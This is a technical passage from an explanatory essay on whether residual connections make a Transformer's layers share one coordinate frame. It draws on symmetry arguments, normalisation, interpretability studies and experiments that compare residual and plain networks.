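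Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form of this argument. They combine the identity path and the block of layer l into one matrix, T₍ₗ₎ = I + W₍ₗ₎, so that a linear residual network is just a product of such matrices. For any invertible matrices M₍ₗ₎, the replacement

T₍ₗ₎ → M₍ₗ₎ T₍ₗ₎ M₍ₗ₋₁₎⁻¹

leaves the product unchanged, because each M cancels against its inverse in the next layer. The new weights are M₍ₗ₎T₍ₗ₎M₍ₗ₋₁₎⁻¹ − I, and such a matrix always exists. A network of L layers has L − 1 states between its layers, and each can have any invertible d × d change of frame. This gives (L − 1)·d² independent directions in weight space along which the loss is flat. A linear network without residual connections has the same number, so in the linear case the identity path removes no freedom at all.

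If the block has a ReLU and writes ReLU(Wh), no choice of W can produce the −2 that the example needs, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. More generally, Jeong and colleagues argue that a nonlinear block cannot supply the linear term that a mismatch between two frames requires. This leaves only changes in which all the M₍ₗ₎ are the same, and the network's first and last matrices can absorb these.

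The table below compares the four cases for the networks Jeong and colleagues used, which have 16 layers of width 256. The count for ReLU without residual connections follows from Godfrey and colleagues' theorem, with one scale for each of the 256 units in each of 15 states.

| Network | Changes of frame that preserve the function | Continuous directions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no residual connections | Any invertible change, separately for each state | 983,040 |
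| Linear, with residual connections | Any invertible change, separately for each state | 983,040 |
| ReLU, no residual connections | Any order of units and positive rescaling, separately for each state | 3,840 |
| ReLU, with residual connections | One order and one positive rescaling, shared by all states | 256 |

Tying all the states to one coordinate frame requires both the ReLU and the identity path. The ReLU alone removes rotations but still lets each layer order its units independently, while the identity path alone removes nothing.

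Jeong and colleagues argue for this but do not claim a formal theorem. They point to a related result by Marcotte and colleagues about conserved quantities, such as w₁² − w₂² in the earlier example with one hidden unit. Marcotte and colleagues found that, for nonlinear residual blocks, no such quantity depends only on the two weight matrices next to a skip connection. We would expect this if no separate change of frame is possible there, since a continuous symmetry of that kind would normally produce a conserved quantity.

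They also tested the argument on trained networks. They trained a linear network and a ReLU network to classify handwritten digits, then applied a different random rotation to each state between the layers and adjusted the weights by the formula above. They limited each rotation so that no plane turned by more than a chosen angle.

| Largest angle, in radians | Accuracy of the linear network | Accuracy of the ReLU network |
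|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.915 | 0.976 |
| 0.25 | 0.915 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.915 | 0.963 |
| 1 | 0.915 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.915 | 0.103 |

With ten digits, an accuracy of 0.103 is about what guessing would give. At small angles, the ReLU network did better. When the largest angle was half a radian (29 degrees), accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points, so the states need to agree closely but not perfectly. Each column comes from a single trained network. The experiment shows only that the adjustment that works in a linear network fails with a ReLU, since it cannot test every other way of changing the weights.

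Unlike a Transformer, these toy networks add the activation function's output directly to the stream, so its units are the stream's axes. In a Transformer, a write matrix comes after the activation function and can turn a positive hidden value into a negative contribution. An MLP with enough spare ReLU neurons could even compute the missing term (Q′ − Q)x exactly from x, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

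But each block of a pre-norm Transformer receives a normalised copy of x, which is the same for x and 2x (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The block therefore writes the same vector in both cases. The missing term is twice as large for 2x, so a correction that is exactly right for x is only half as large as it should be for 2x. The same is true of attention if we double the vectors at all positions together. The correction can be right for every length of x only if Q′x = Qx, which means that the frame has not changed.

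This rules out an exact change of frame for arbitrary vectors, but a good approximation may still be possible for the vectors that actually occur, whose lengths may vary much less. A block can also learn to subtract a particular feature from one direction and write it along another. The network has to learn this as part of its computation, whereas the change of frame in the two-matrix network needed no extra computation.

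### What normalisation leaves free

Without normalisation, a Transformer's stream would permit any invertible change of frame, as long as every state shared it. Normalisation narrows the choice. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, multiplies it by √d and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (√d · x / ‖x‖),

where γ is the list of gains and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The division is compatible with every rotation, because Qx is as long as x. It is not compatible with stretching the stream along one direction, which would change the lengths of different vectors by different factors. (Rescaling the whole stream uniformly is still harmless, because the normalisation undoes it.)

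The gains restrict the rotations further. Suppose there are two coordinates with gains of 3 and 1, so the normalisation stretches vectors along the first axis. After a quarter turn, the stretched direction lies along the second axis, and we can compensate by swapping the gains. After a 45-degree turn, it lies along a diagonal, which no pair of gains can reproduce because each gain acts on only one axis. If the gains are all distinct, the only rotations and reflections we can still compensate for are signed permutations, which can reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them.

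Sweeney proves this and shows that the condition on the gains allows two coordinates to have the same gain in some normalisations, as long as their gains differ in at least one. He checked the stored gains of five public models with up to about 1.2 billion parameters. Individual normalisations had up to 345 coordinates with tied gains, but no two coordinates were tied in every normalisation of a model.

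LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates before it rescales the vector. This rules out flipping the signs of only some coordinates. For example, the vector (1, 3) has the average 2, so subtraction gives (−1, 1). If we flip the sign of the first coordinate beforehand, we get (−1, 3), which has the average 1 and becomes (−2, 2). The correct result in the new frame is (1, 1), which is (−1, 1) with its first sign flipped. Flipping every sign works because the average flips too, and reordering the coordinates works because the average stays the same.

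However, these limits depend on how we store the weights. A normalisation's gains act just before the read matrices, so we can multiply them into those matrices and set all the gains to 1. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, show that we can also move LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the weights. The subtraction is linear, so they apply it in advance to the token table and to everything the blocks write. The stream then always has an average of zero, and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm. Neither step changes the network's output, and together they permit any rotation of the stream.

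| How the model stores its normalisation | Changes of frame that preserve the function |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm with separate gains | Any order of the coordinates, one sign for all |
| RMSNorm with separate gains | Any order of the coordinates, any sign for each |
| Either, with gains and subtraction absorbed into other matrices | Any rotation or reflection |

In every row, the same change must apply to all the states. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has 8,386,560 free angles. If Llama-2-7B had no residual connections, each of its 65 states could have its own rotation, for about 545 million free angles in total. With residual connections, all 65 states must share one rotation, which leaves about 8.4 million.

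The architecture gives the states a common frame, but it does not determine which frame. Axis 17 of one state is the same axis as axis 17 of the next, but the argument does not show that this axis has a meaning of its own. We could rotate the entire stream until every feature is spread over thousands of coordinates, and the network would produce the same outputs. The argument therefore supports shared directions much more directly than it supports meanings for individual coordinates.

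Sweeney confirmed the permitted changes numerically. He randomly relabelled the coordinates of seven models, using signed permutations for models with RMSNorm and plain permutations for those with LayerNorm, and compared the scores the models assign to possible outputs before and after. The largest difference was 0.000128, which is within rounding error. When he flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which LayerNorm does not allow, the error was 105.8. When he made a permitted change in TinyLlama without applying it to the constants that some blocks add to the stream, the error was 10.1.

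Gong and colleagues ran a similar check on an untrained Transformer with about 1 million weights. A single shared rotation had essentially no effect on the predicted probabilities. The effect was still very small with LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, presumably because subtracting the average treats only the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the rest. When they gave each weight matrix its own random rotation, the predictions changed considerably more, though much less than after other distortions such as stretching. An untrained network has no learned representations to disrupt, so this experiment probably understates the damage that unshared rotations would do to a trained one.

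### What it costs to rotate each block separately

Ashkboos and colleagues encountered the shared frame while trying to make language models smaller. They planned to rotate the stream so that most of the variation in its vectors fell on a few coordinates, and then delete the remaining coordinates from every matrix. To find the rotation, they collected the vectors a model produces on sample texts and computed the principal components, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the vectors vary along them. With these directions as axes, the last coordinates vary least, so deleting them changes the vectors least.

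Originally they intended to use one rotation for the whole model. They soon found that the signals at different blocks "were not aligned", so a rotation that suited one block did not suit the others. They therefore gave each block its own. The read and write matrices can absorb these rotations as before, but the identity path cannot, since it has no weights. To get from the frame Q to the frame Q′, they had to put a new matrix on it:

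Q′Qᵀ(Qx) = Q′x.

If all the blocks use the same rotation, this matrix is the identity and can be left out. Otherwise the model must multiply by an extra d × d matrix at every block each time it runs. For Llama-2-7B at full width, the 64 extra matrices would add about 1.07 billion entries to a model with just under 7 billion parameters. The method is still worthwhile because deleting coordinates shrinks these matrices along with all the others. On one type of consumer hardware, the largest Llama-2 model needed 64 per cent of its original computation with a quarter of its coordinates deleted.

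The frame argument predicts the matrix on the identity path. But the observation that made this matrix necessary might seem to contradict the claim that the states share a code, because if each block needs its own rotation, perhaps each state encodes its features differently.

Principal components can differ between two states even when every feature keeps the same direction, because they also depend on how much each feature varies. Suppose that "plural" lies along (1, 0) and "French" along (0, 1) in both states. In the first state, the vectors vary ten times as much along "plural" as along "French", and in the second it is the other way round. If we can keep only one coordinate, the best choice is the first axis in the first state and the second axis in the second state, so the best rotations for the two states differ by a quarter turn. Ashkboos and colleagues' finding therefore shows that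 the variation shifts to different directions along the stream, but not whether the directions of individual features change too.

Sweeney notes that QuaRot, a related method for storing models at lower precision, relies on the same compatibility between RMSNorm and rotations. The freedom to rotate the stream is useful in practice as well as in proofs. Sweeney also warns that rotation causes a problem for anyone who works with individual coordinates. After a general rotation, a short list of important coordinates no longer corresponds to any short list of the new coordinates.

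The strength of the tie depends on how much the identity path contributes to the sum. If we rotate the frame after a block but put no extra matrix on the identity path, the sum is wrong by (Q′ − Q)x, whose length is at most twice that of x. When the block writes a vector a hundred times as long as x, this error is at most 2 per cent of what it writes. Gong and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the identity path is absent or weak compared with the block's output. Each state can then have its own rotation again, and only neighbouring matrices have to agree. A residual connection therefore ties the layers' frames together only if the vector it carries is large enough compared with the block's output.

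### Every token position shares the frame

So far, x has been the vector at a single token position. A Transformer has a residual stream at every position, and these streams also share a frame, partly for a different reason.

At a given depth, the network applies the same weights at every position. If one position used the frame Q₁ and another used Q₂, the read matrix would have to equal both W_inQ₁ᵀ and W_inQ₂ᵀ. Suppose "plural" lies along (1, 0) and "French" along (0, 1) at odd positions, but the code is rotated by a quarter turn at even positions, so that "plural" lies along (0, 1) there. An MLP neuron that detects French words by reading the second coordinate would then also respond to English plurals, but only at even positions.

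A network could in principle avoid this confusion by marking each position as odd or even in the stream and learning separate neurons for the two cases. But it would need roughly twice as many neurons to do the same job and would gain nothing.

The way in which the weights learn points in the same direction. Gelberg and colleagues write out the gradient for each weight matrix in a Transformer, and in every case it is a sum over the token positions:

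gradient of W = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ,

where aₜ is the vector that the matrix receives at position t, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that the matrix produces there. A training step therefore adjusts the matrix to all positions together. If a feature had a different direction at each position, every position would call for a different change to the same weights, and the changes would partly cancel.

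Even without residual connections, a Transformer would use the same matrices at every position of a layer, so the positions would still share a frame at that depth. But it would lose the link from one depth to the next.

Attention adds a second link between positions. For one head, the state at position t after the attention block is

xₜ + Σₛ αₜₛ W_O W_V xₛ,

where αₜₛ is the weight that position t gives to position s. (The normalisation of each xₛ is left out here.) The vectors from all the source positions pass through the same value and output matrices, and the results end up in one sum with xₜ. If one source position used a turned code, its contribution would be wrong in just the way that the written vector was in the example at the beginning. Here the residual connection matters again, because it adds what attention brings from elsewhere to what was already at position t.

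The sum allows a fact to change direction when it moves between positions. The matrix W_O W_V can map one direction to another, and it often has to, since "this word is plural" and "the previous word is plural" are different facts and should have different directions. For instance, MadHatter's adjective head writes "licensed" at the position of "red" instead of copying "noun" there from "apple". The shared frame only ensures that "licensed" lies on the same axis wherever the head writes it, so a later block can read it at any position with the same weights.

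## Can a direction still change its meaning along the residual stream?

A shared coordinate system determines where each axis points, but not what the network stores along it. Suppose the stream holds (1, 0), where the first axis represents "plural" and the second is empty. A block adds (−1, 1), which leaves (0, 1), so the second axis now represents "plural". A later block that still reads the first axis gets 0. Another block can then use the first axis for "French", giving the same direction two meanings at different points in the network.

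Unlike a change of frame, such a move requires computation every time the network runs. To turn the content x by a rotation R, a block must write (R − I)x, because x + (R − I)x = Rx. In the example, R is the quarter turn, so the block writes (R − I)(1, 0) = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).

### What it costs to move a feature

A single ReLU neuron can move "plural" if the feature is never negative. It reads the first axis and writes (−1, 1), scaled by what it read. If the feature can be negative, the block needs another neuron for the negative values, so moving k dimensions takes between k and 2k neurons. An attention head can do the same if each position attends only to itself. The head moves the content from the old directions to the new ones, using one dimension of its value space for each dimension moved.

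For a stream as wide as that of Llama-2-7B, the costs are as follows.

| Dimensions moved | ReLU neurons, if values can be negative | Value dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 128 | 256 | 128 (one head) |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 4,096 (all 32 heads of a layer) |

A ReLU MLP four times as wide as the residual stream would use half its neurons to rotate the whole stream once. An attention block would use all its heads for the same rotation, leaving none to bring in information from other positions.

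Normalisation makes the move inexact, as it does with a change of frame. Adding (−1, 1) moves (1, 0) completely, to (0, 1). The same write turns (2, 0) into (1, 1), which leaves half of the feature in its old place, and turns (0.5, 0) into (−0.5, 1). *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) makes the general point that a block can match the length of the stream only on average across tokens.

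The identity path carries a feature forward without any weights, and every later block can read it from the same direction. Moving the feature to another direction requires weights, which weight decay penalises. The identity path also carries gradients from each later reader straight back to the block that wrote the feature, so that block and its readers adjust to the same vector during training. This is probably the best way to understand MadHatter's "little bit of an incentive", which still allows a feature to move if the move benefits the network.

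A small turn requires a shorter write than a large one, but not fewer neurons. Turning a feature of length 1 by an angle θ requires a write of length 2 sin(θ/2), which is 1.41 for a quarter turn and 0.09 for five degrees. A block could easily cause a five-degree turn as a side effect of doing something else.

A feature's direction can also change while its original component stays intact. If a block adds (0, 1) to (1, 0), the result is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the original vector, but a later block that reads the first axis still gets 1. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions at the start and end of the layers where it takes shape. A cosine that low could mean that blocks moved the concept out of its original direction, but it would also result if they removed nothing and added a perpendicular vector 3.4 times as long as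 the original.

### Reading, writing and deleting

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used account of how blocks share the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each block reads from one subspace and writes to another. Attention heads use small subspaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without affecting each other.

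To find out how strongly a later block reads what an earlier one wrote, Elhage and colleagues multiply the later read matrix by the earlier write matrix. The entries of the product are "virtual weights", which connect the two blocks as if they were adjacent. Suppose neurons A and B in an early MLP write (2, 0) and (1, 3), and neurons C and D in a later MLP read with the weights (1, 0) and (−3, 1). Leaving normalisation aside, the virtual weights are these:

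| | A writes (2, 0) | B writes (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| C reads with (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| D reads with (−3, 1) | −6 | 0 |

When A has an activation of 1, it lowers D's input by 6. B has no effect on D, because −3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 0. Both matrices must use the same frame, but any frame works, because a rotation of the whole stream cancels in the product.

However, virtual weights describe only the direct path. If a block between the two MLPs turns A's (2, 0) into (0, 2), then C receives 0 instead of 2 and D receives 2 instead of −6. The table would stay the same, since it is computed from only the two outer matrices. A virtual weight describes the whole connection only if no block in between moves, deletes or otherwise responds to the content.

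Deleting information from the residual stream can free space for new information. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is 100 times its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect space to be scarce. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading a vector and writing its negative, which they call "memory management".

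Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of later heads removing an earlier head's output in a four-layer language model with a hidden size of 512. They measured how much of the output *b* of one first-layer head was present in each later state *a*, using the ratio *a*·*b*/‖*b*‖², which is 1 if the whole vector is there. The ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to *b*, and together they removed about 91 per cent of it in the median case.

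To check that these heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues removed that head's output from the input to these heads' value matrices. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, so most of the deletion depended on the heads receiving that output.

This deletion makes the results of a common method, direct logit attribution, misleading. The method multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix, as if the output had reached the end of the stream unchanged. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". Its apparent contribution was much the same when the researchers gave the head an unrelated text as input, so it could not have come from the cupboard sentence. The study covers one head in one small model. It shows that the head's output was deleted but not that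 it was relocated, since the later heads may have removed a vector that the network no longer needed.

Moving information from one direction to another should leave a recognisable trace in the weights. A neuron that reads a direction a of length 1 and writes b − a, where b is a perpendicular direction of the same length, has a cosine of −0.71 between its input and output weights. A neuron that only deletes a has a cosine of −1. These angles are meaningful because normalisation permits only changes of basis that preserve them, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out.

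Gerstner and Schütze classify a cosine below −0.5 as depletion, so their count of depletion neurons would include neurons that move a feature as well as those that erase it. Another class covers neurons whose output is perpendicular to everything they read. These neurons write something new and leave what they read in place. Neurons between the extremes write a related concept, for example "Dublin" in response to "Ireland".

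Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared whole layer outputs instead of single neurons. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and computed the cosine between what each layer writes and what the stream already holds. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing existing content, a positive one as strengthening it, and zero as writing something new. After a short positive phase, the cosine was mostly negative in the first half of the network. It changed sign abruptly around the middle and was mostly positive in the second half.

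This doesn't necessarily contradict Gerstner and Schütze, who found the neurons that reinforce their input in early-middle layers and more depletion later. The studies may be measuring different things, since we can't tell from a neuron's weights how often it is active, and a layer's output also includes attention. Csordás and colleagues also warn that a cosine can miss new features if a layer erases something at the same time. In the move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), for example, the layer writes (−1, 1), which has a cosine of −0.71 with the stream. Writing (−1, −1) would give the same cosine, even though it puts the opposite value on the second axis.

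### How depth changes the size of a feature

Even if no block changes a feature, later blocks usually receive it smaller relative to the stream, because the stream usually grows. Suppose L blocks write independent vectors of length 1. The expected squared length of their sum is L, so its length is about √L. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this estimate to show how large a write must be to overwrite the stream. After 64 writes, the stream has a length of about 8, so the next block would need to write a vector of about that length. If all 64 writes pointed in the same direction, the stream's length would be 64.

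The length of the residual stream grows by different amounts in different models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that it increased by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers analysed. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes nearly exponential growth in pre-norm models, which would require later blocks to write longer and longer vectors.

After normalisation, this growth makes early content a smaller part of the vector. Suppose the "plural" component of a normalised vector of length 1 is 0.5 early on, and no later block changes that feature in the stream. Once the stream is 4.3 times as long, as in GPT-2, the normalised component is only 0.12. With Gemma's factor of 1.5, it would be 0.33. The layers still share the "plural" direction, but a neuron with a fixed threshold of 0.3 would detect the feature in GPT-2's early layer and miss it in the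 later one. A block can therefore make old content less important without deleting it, by adding enough other content.

The stream's growth also makes it harder for later blocks to change its direction. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a stream of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a stream of length 8 by only about 7 degrees. Later blocks could compensate with larger weights, although weight decay discourages this. Csordás and colleagues found that layer outputs in Llama 3.1 70B grew more slowly than the stream. Their size relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. We should therefore expect directions to be more stable in much of the second half, because each block there changes the stream less.

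The normalisation gains have a separate effect, because each block has its own. Suppose a feature lies along (0.6, 0.8) in the stream. A block with gains of 1 and 1 receives it in that direction, while a block with gains of 3 and 1 receives it along (1.8, 0.8). The cosine between the two is 0.87, although the feature's direction in the stream is the same. To compare what two blocks read, we should first multiply each block's gains into its read matrices. Otherwise we might mistake different gains for different codes.

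According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), the gains of standard language models change in both size and direction with depth. About 99 per cent of each head's dimensions follow a single trajectory, and a few outlier dimensions cause the change in direction. If this holds generally, different gains mostly rescale what the blocks read and distort only features that rely on those few dimensions.

### Does addition require a common meaning?

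*Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space* (Singh, 2023) makes the much stronger claim that layers could not add their vectors, and a Transformer could not work coherently, unless the dimensions had the same meaning in every layer. Singh uses this claim to argue that every activation of the hidden size, including the outputs of layers and normalisations, is an "embedding vector" like those in the token table. That conclusion is almost true by definition, because Singh defines an embedding vector as a hidden activation of that size, so the substantive claim is that the dimensions must share a meaning across layers.

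A direction can change its meaning along the residual stream, although Singh lists the residual sum among four operations that supposedly require the meaning to stay fixed. Suppose a block's input encodes "plural" as (1, 0) and the block adds (−1, 1). The result is (0, 1), so "plural" is now on the second axis instead of the first. Addition only requires both vectors to use the same coordinate system, and later blocks only need to have learned which direction now encodes the feature.

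Another is the sum over attention heads, which has the same limitation. Each head has its own output matrix and can write different features to different directions.

Many models use the same table to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, so the last state must be comparable with the vectors in the table. But the same direction has a different meaning at each end of the network. The direction for "cat" means that the current word is "cat" at the input, and that "cat" is likely to come next at the output. In models with separate tables, Elhage and colleagues observe that the direct path from input to output tends to represent which word often follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so we shouldn't expect the output matrix to be the inverse of the input table.

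Finally, in some Transformers, every decoder layer receives an encoder's vectors through key and value matrices, which can translate between different codes. Unless the encoder and decoder also share a token table or some other connection, we could rotate the encoder's whole stream and adjust these matrices to compensate, and the decoder would receive exactly the same keys and values. Cross-attention therefore does not even require the encoder and decoder to share a frame.

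Singh concludes that all layers work at the same level of abstraction, contrary to the usual view that later layers represent more abstract features. This would not follow even if every direction kept its meaning, because an early layer could write "noun" along one direction and a late layer could write "sarcastic" along another that had been empty until then. Elhage and colleagues found that token vectors mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves room for later layers to do this.

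Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, make a milder argument from a shared space to shared meaning. They write that the common stream enables components to develop a collective understanding of features and their directions. The word "enables" is defensible because a shared space makes such agreement possible, though it does not guarantee agreement. Their plots of GPT-2 and LLaMA show a clear separation between attention and MLP outputs in the intermediate layers, so blocks that add to the same stream can still write quite different kinds of vectors.

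### In what sense is the stream linear?

Elhage and colleagues call the stream's structure "deeply linear", and many methods for interpreting or steering models rely on a similar assumption. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what the stream is linear with respect to. A late state is linear in the blocks' contributions because it is their unweighted sum. But each contribution depends nonlinearly on the earlier ones, through activation functions, normalisation and attention. If we add a vector v to the stream at layer 5, the state at layer 20 is generally not the old state plus v, because the blocks in between receive different inputs and write different outputs.

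Hewitt correctly adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same formal sense, because its current state is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the latest and 0 for the rest. Calling a network linear therefore proves very little. But residual connections give early writes a weight of 1, so they remain terms in the later sum, although other terms may cancel them. Without those connections, an early vector is gone, and its content survives only if each layer computes it again. The argument that a feature keeps its direction by default needs only this additive structure, so it holds even if the later blocks are nonlinear.

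*Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) shows that the scores for the next token also split exactly into one contribution per block if we hold the scaling factor of the last RMSNorm fixed. This split explains a result after the fact, but it does not predict what happens if a block writes something else, because that can change the scaling factor. Suppose two blocks write (3, 0) and (0, 4). The sum has a length of 5, so dividing by the length gives contributions of 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the first block's write, the length falls to 4 and the second block's contribution rises to 1, although it wrote the same vector as before.

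Attention has a comparable special case. If we record a model's attention weights on a text and hold them fixed, each head becomes a linear map. Elhage and colleagues mainly studied models with no MLPs and ignored normalisation. With fixed attention weights, the final scores in those models are a linear function of the tokens. Hewitt's objection still applies to full Transformers, because their MLPs and normalisation are nonlinear even with fixed attention weights.

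Hewitt does not deny that adding vectors to the stream often has the intended effect. He thinks residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information, but he wants researchers to justify each method by its results, not by the architecture. The same standard applies to shared directions, since the architecture makes it easy to keep a feature in the same direction, but researchers have to study trained networks to find out how often this happens.

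## What happens when networks are trained without residual connections?

One test is to train the same network with residual connections and without them (a plain network), then compare the codes in the layers of each version. If residual connections make layers use similar codes, the layers of the plain network should agree much less. But deep plain networks are also hard to train, so their layers may disagree because the network has learned little.

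### The same geometry along different directions

For this test, Jiang and colleagues trained two nine-layer MLPs to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. They compared each layer's vectors with those of the last layer, using cosine similarity and CKA. They also applied the last layer's classifier directly to the earlier layers. The classifier identifies each digit by a fixed direction, so it can work on an earlier layer only if the digits lie along roughly the same directions there.

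In the plain network, CKA did not follow the other two measures and could be high where the classifier did poorly. In the residual network, CKA and the classifier's accuracy agreed from layer to layer.

A small example shows how the plain network's result could arise. Suppose the last layer represents the digit 3 as (1, 0) and the digit 8 as (0, 1), and the classifier picks the larger coordinate. If an earlier layer swaps the two coordinates, CKA between the two layers is still 1, but the classifier gets every input wrong when applied to the earlier layer. We should expect such mismatches in a plain ReLU network, because each layer can order its units in any way without affecting the loss.

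Jiang and colleagues conclude that the residual connections remove the "rotation ambiguity". Their result is consistent with this, but they did not fit a rotation between the plain network's layers and check whether the classifier then worked, as McCann did between separate training runs of his autoencoder. We therefore know that the classifier failed despite the layers' similar geometry, but not how much of the gap a rotation would close.

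### Which direction each layer reads most strongly

Jeong and colleagues compared weights instead of vectors. Any matrix has an input direction that it amplifies most, the leading right singular vector v₁, which it maps to the direction of the leading left singular vector u₁. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) maps (1, 0) to (0, 3) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), so v₁ is (1, 0) and u₁ is (0, 1). If the next layer's v₁ is (0.8, 0.6), the input-side alignment of the two layers is the cosine between their v₁ vectors, 0.8. The measure ignores sign, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) describe the same singular direction, and averages over all pairs of adjacent layers. Output-side alignment is the same calculation with u₁.

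The networks in the table have 16 layers of width 256 and learned to classify MNIST digits. All values are averages over three training runs. The last column includes all singular directions, weighted by how strongly each matrix amplifies them. For comparison, random directions in 256 dimensions have an average alignment of 0.05.

| Residual connections | Activation | Accuracy | Input side | Output side | Input side, all directions |
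|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ReLU | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.249 |
| Yes | Tanh | 0.970 | 0.846 | 0.058 | 0.283 |
| Yes | Division by the vector's length | 0.957 | 0.435 | 0.548 | 0.311 |
| Yes | None | 0.909 | 0.257 | 0.260 | 0.061 |
| No | ReLU | 0.727 | 0.360 | 0.647 | 0.088 |
| No | GELU | 0.939 | 0.225 | 0.637 | 0.083 |
| No | None | 0.706 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. With ReLU, residual connections raise the input-side alignment from 0.36 to 0.96. Without an activation function, they raise it much less, as the frame argument predicts, because a linear residual network can still change its frame at every layer.

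But the 0.96 is for only one of 256 directions. Over all directions, the residual ReLU network scores 0.249. The measure compares the second direction of one layer with the second of the next, and so on, so two layers that amplify the same directions in a different order would score low. The 0.249 may therefore understate the similarity, but it is far from showing that the layers read the same directions throughout the space.

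The activation that divides a vector by its length serves as a control because it is nonlinear but has no preferred axes, so rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Jeong and colleagues take its score of 0.435 as evidence that a nonlinearity must have preferred axes to produce strong alignment. Measured over all directions, though, this network scores higher than the ReLU network. Its low score also has a different cause from the linear network's. The gradients summed over all of training had an alignment of 0.48 with this activation and 0.85 in the linear network. The linear network therefore lost most of its alignment between the gradients and the weights, whereas the control's summed gradients were only weakly aligned to begin with.

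Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero, provides more convincing evidence. The function-preserving changes are the same for every slope between 0 and 1, but the alignment is 0.27 with a slope of 0.9 and 0.91 with a slope of 0.1. A slope of 0.9 makes the activation almost linear, so a rotation between layers changes the function only slightly. How firmly the frame is fixed depends both on which changes of frame preserve the function exactly and on how much the other changes alter it.

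### Gradients align before weights do

Before the first update, the weights of adjacent layers in the residual ReLU network had an alignment of 0.04, no higher than chance, but their gradients had an alignment of 0.95.

A weight matrix's gradient is a sum of products gₜaₜᵀ, where gₜ is an error signal and aₜ is the vector the matrix received, so for a single input the gradient's leading input direction is aₜ. With a residual connection, the next block receives aₜ plus what the first block wrote. We estimate from these networks' initial weights that a block's first write is about 0.4 times as long as its input. If the write is perpendicular to the input, the two blocks' inputs have a cosine of 0.93, close to the alignment that Jeong and colleagues measured.

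They emphasise the return path, along which the identity connection delivers similar error signals to neighbouring blocks, but their measurements suggest that the forward path matters more for the ReLU network. At the end of training, the input side of its gradients, which depends on the vectors the blocks receive, still had an alignment of 0.79. The output side, which depends on the error signals, had an alignment of 0.04.

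The plain ReLU network's gradients started at 0.36 to 0.37, well above chance even though the network has no residual connections. This is probably because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Two independent random vectors with their negative entries set to zero have an expected cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32, because their remaining nonzero entries are all positive. Some of the alignment in the table may therefore come from ReLU's lack of negative outputs. This cannot explain all of it, since tanh outputs are not skewed towards positive values and the residual tanh network still reaches 0.85.

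To see how the gradients affect the weights, Jeong and colleagues trained linear and ReLU residual networks from very small initial weights, so that the first updates would dominate. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the linear network's weights had an alignment of 0.99. By epoch 15, alignment had fallen to about 0.19, and the layers' leading directions had turned by 83 to 90 degrees since the first epoch. In the ReLU network, these directions had turned by 15 to 31 degrees, mostly together, and alignment stayed near 0.95.

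The linear network drifted because Adam, unlike gradient flow, also moves along the flat directions of the loss. Jeong and colleagues confirmed this in a further run by removing the part of every update that lay along these directions. Alignment then stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the period in which it had previously collapsed. This was a single run on one small network, and some alignment still faded later for reasons they couldn't identify.

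### Did the plain networks simply learn less?

The plain ReLU network classified only 73 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with 98 per cent for the residual network. Poor training could explain the plain network's low alignment, since there is no reason to expect a layer that has learned little to resemble its neighbours.

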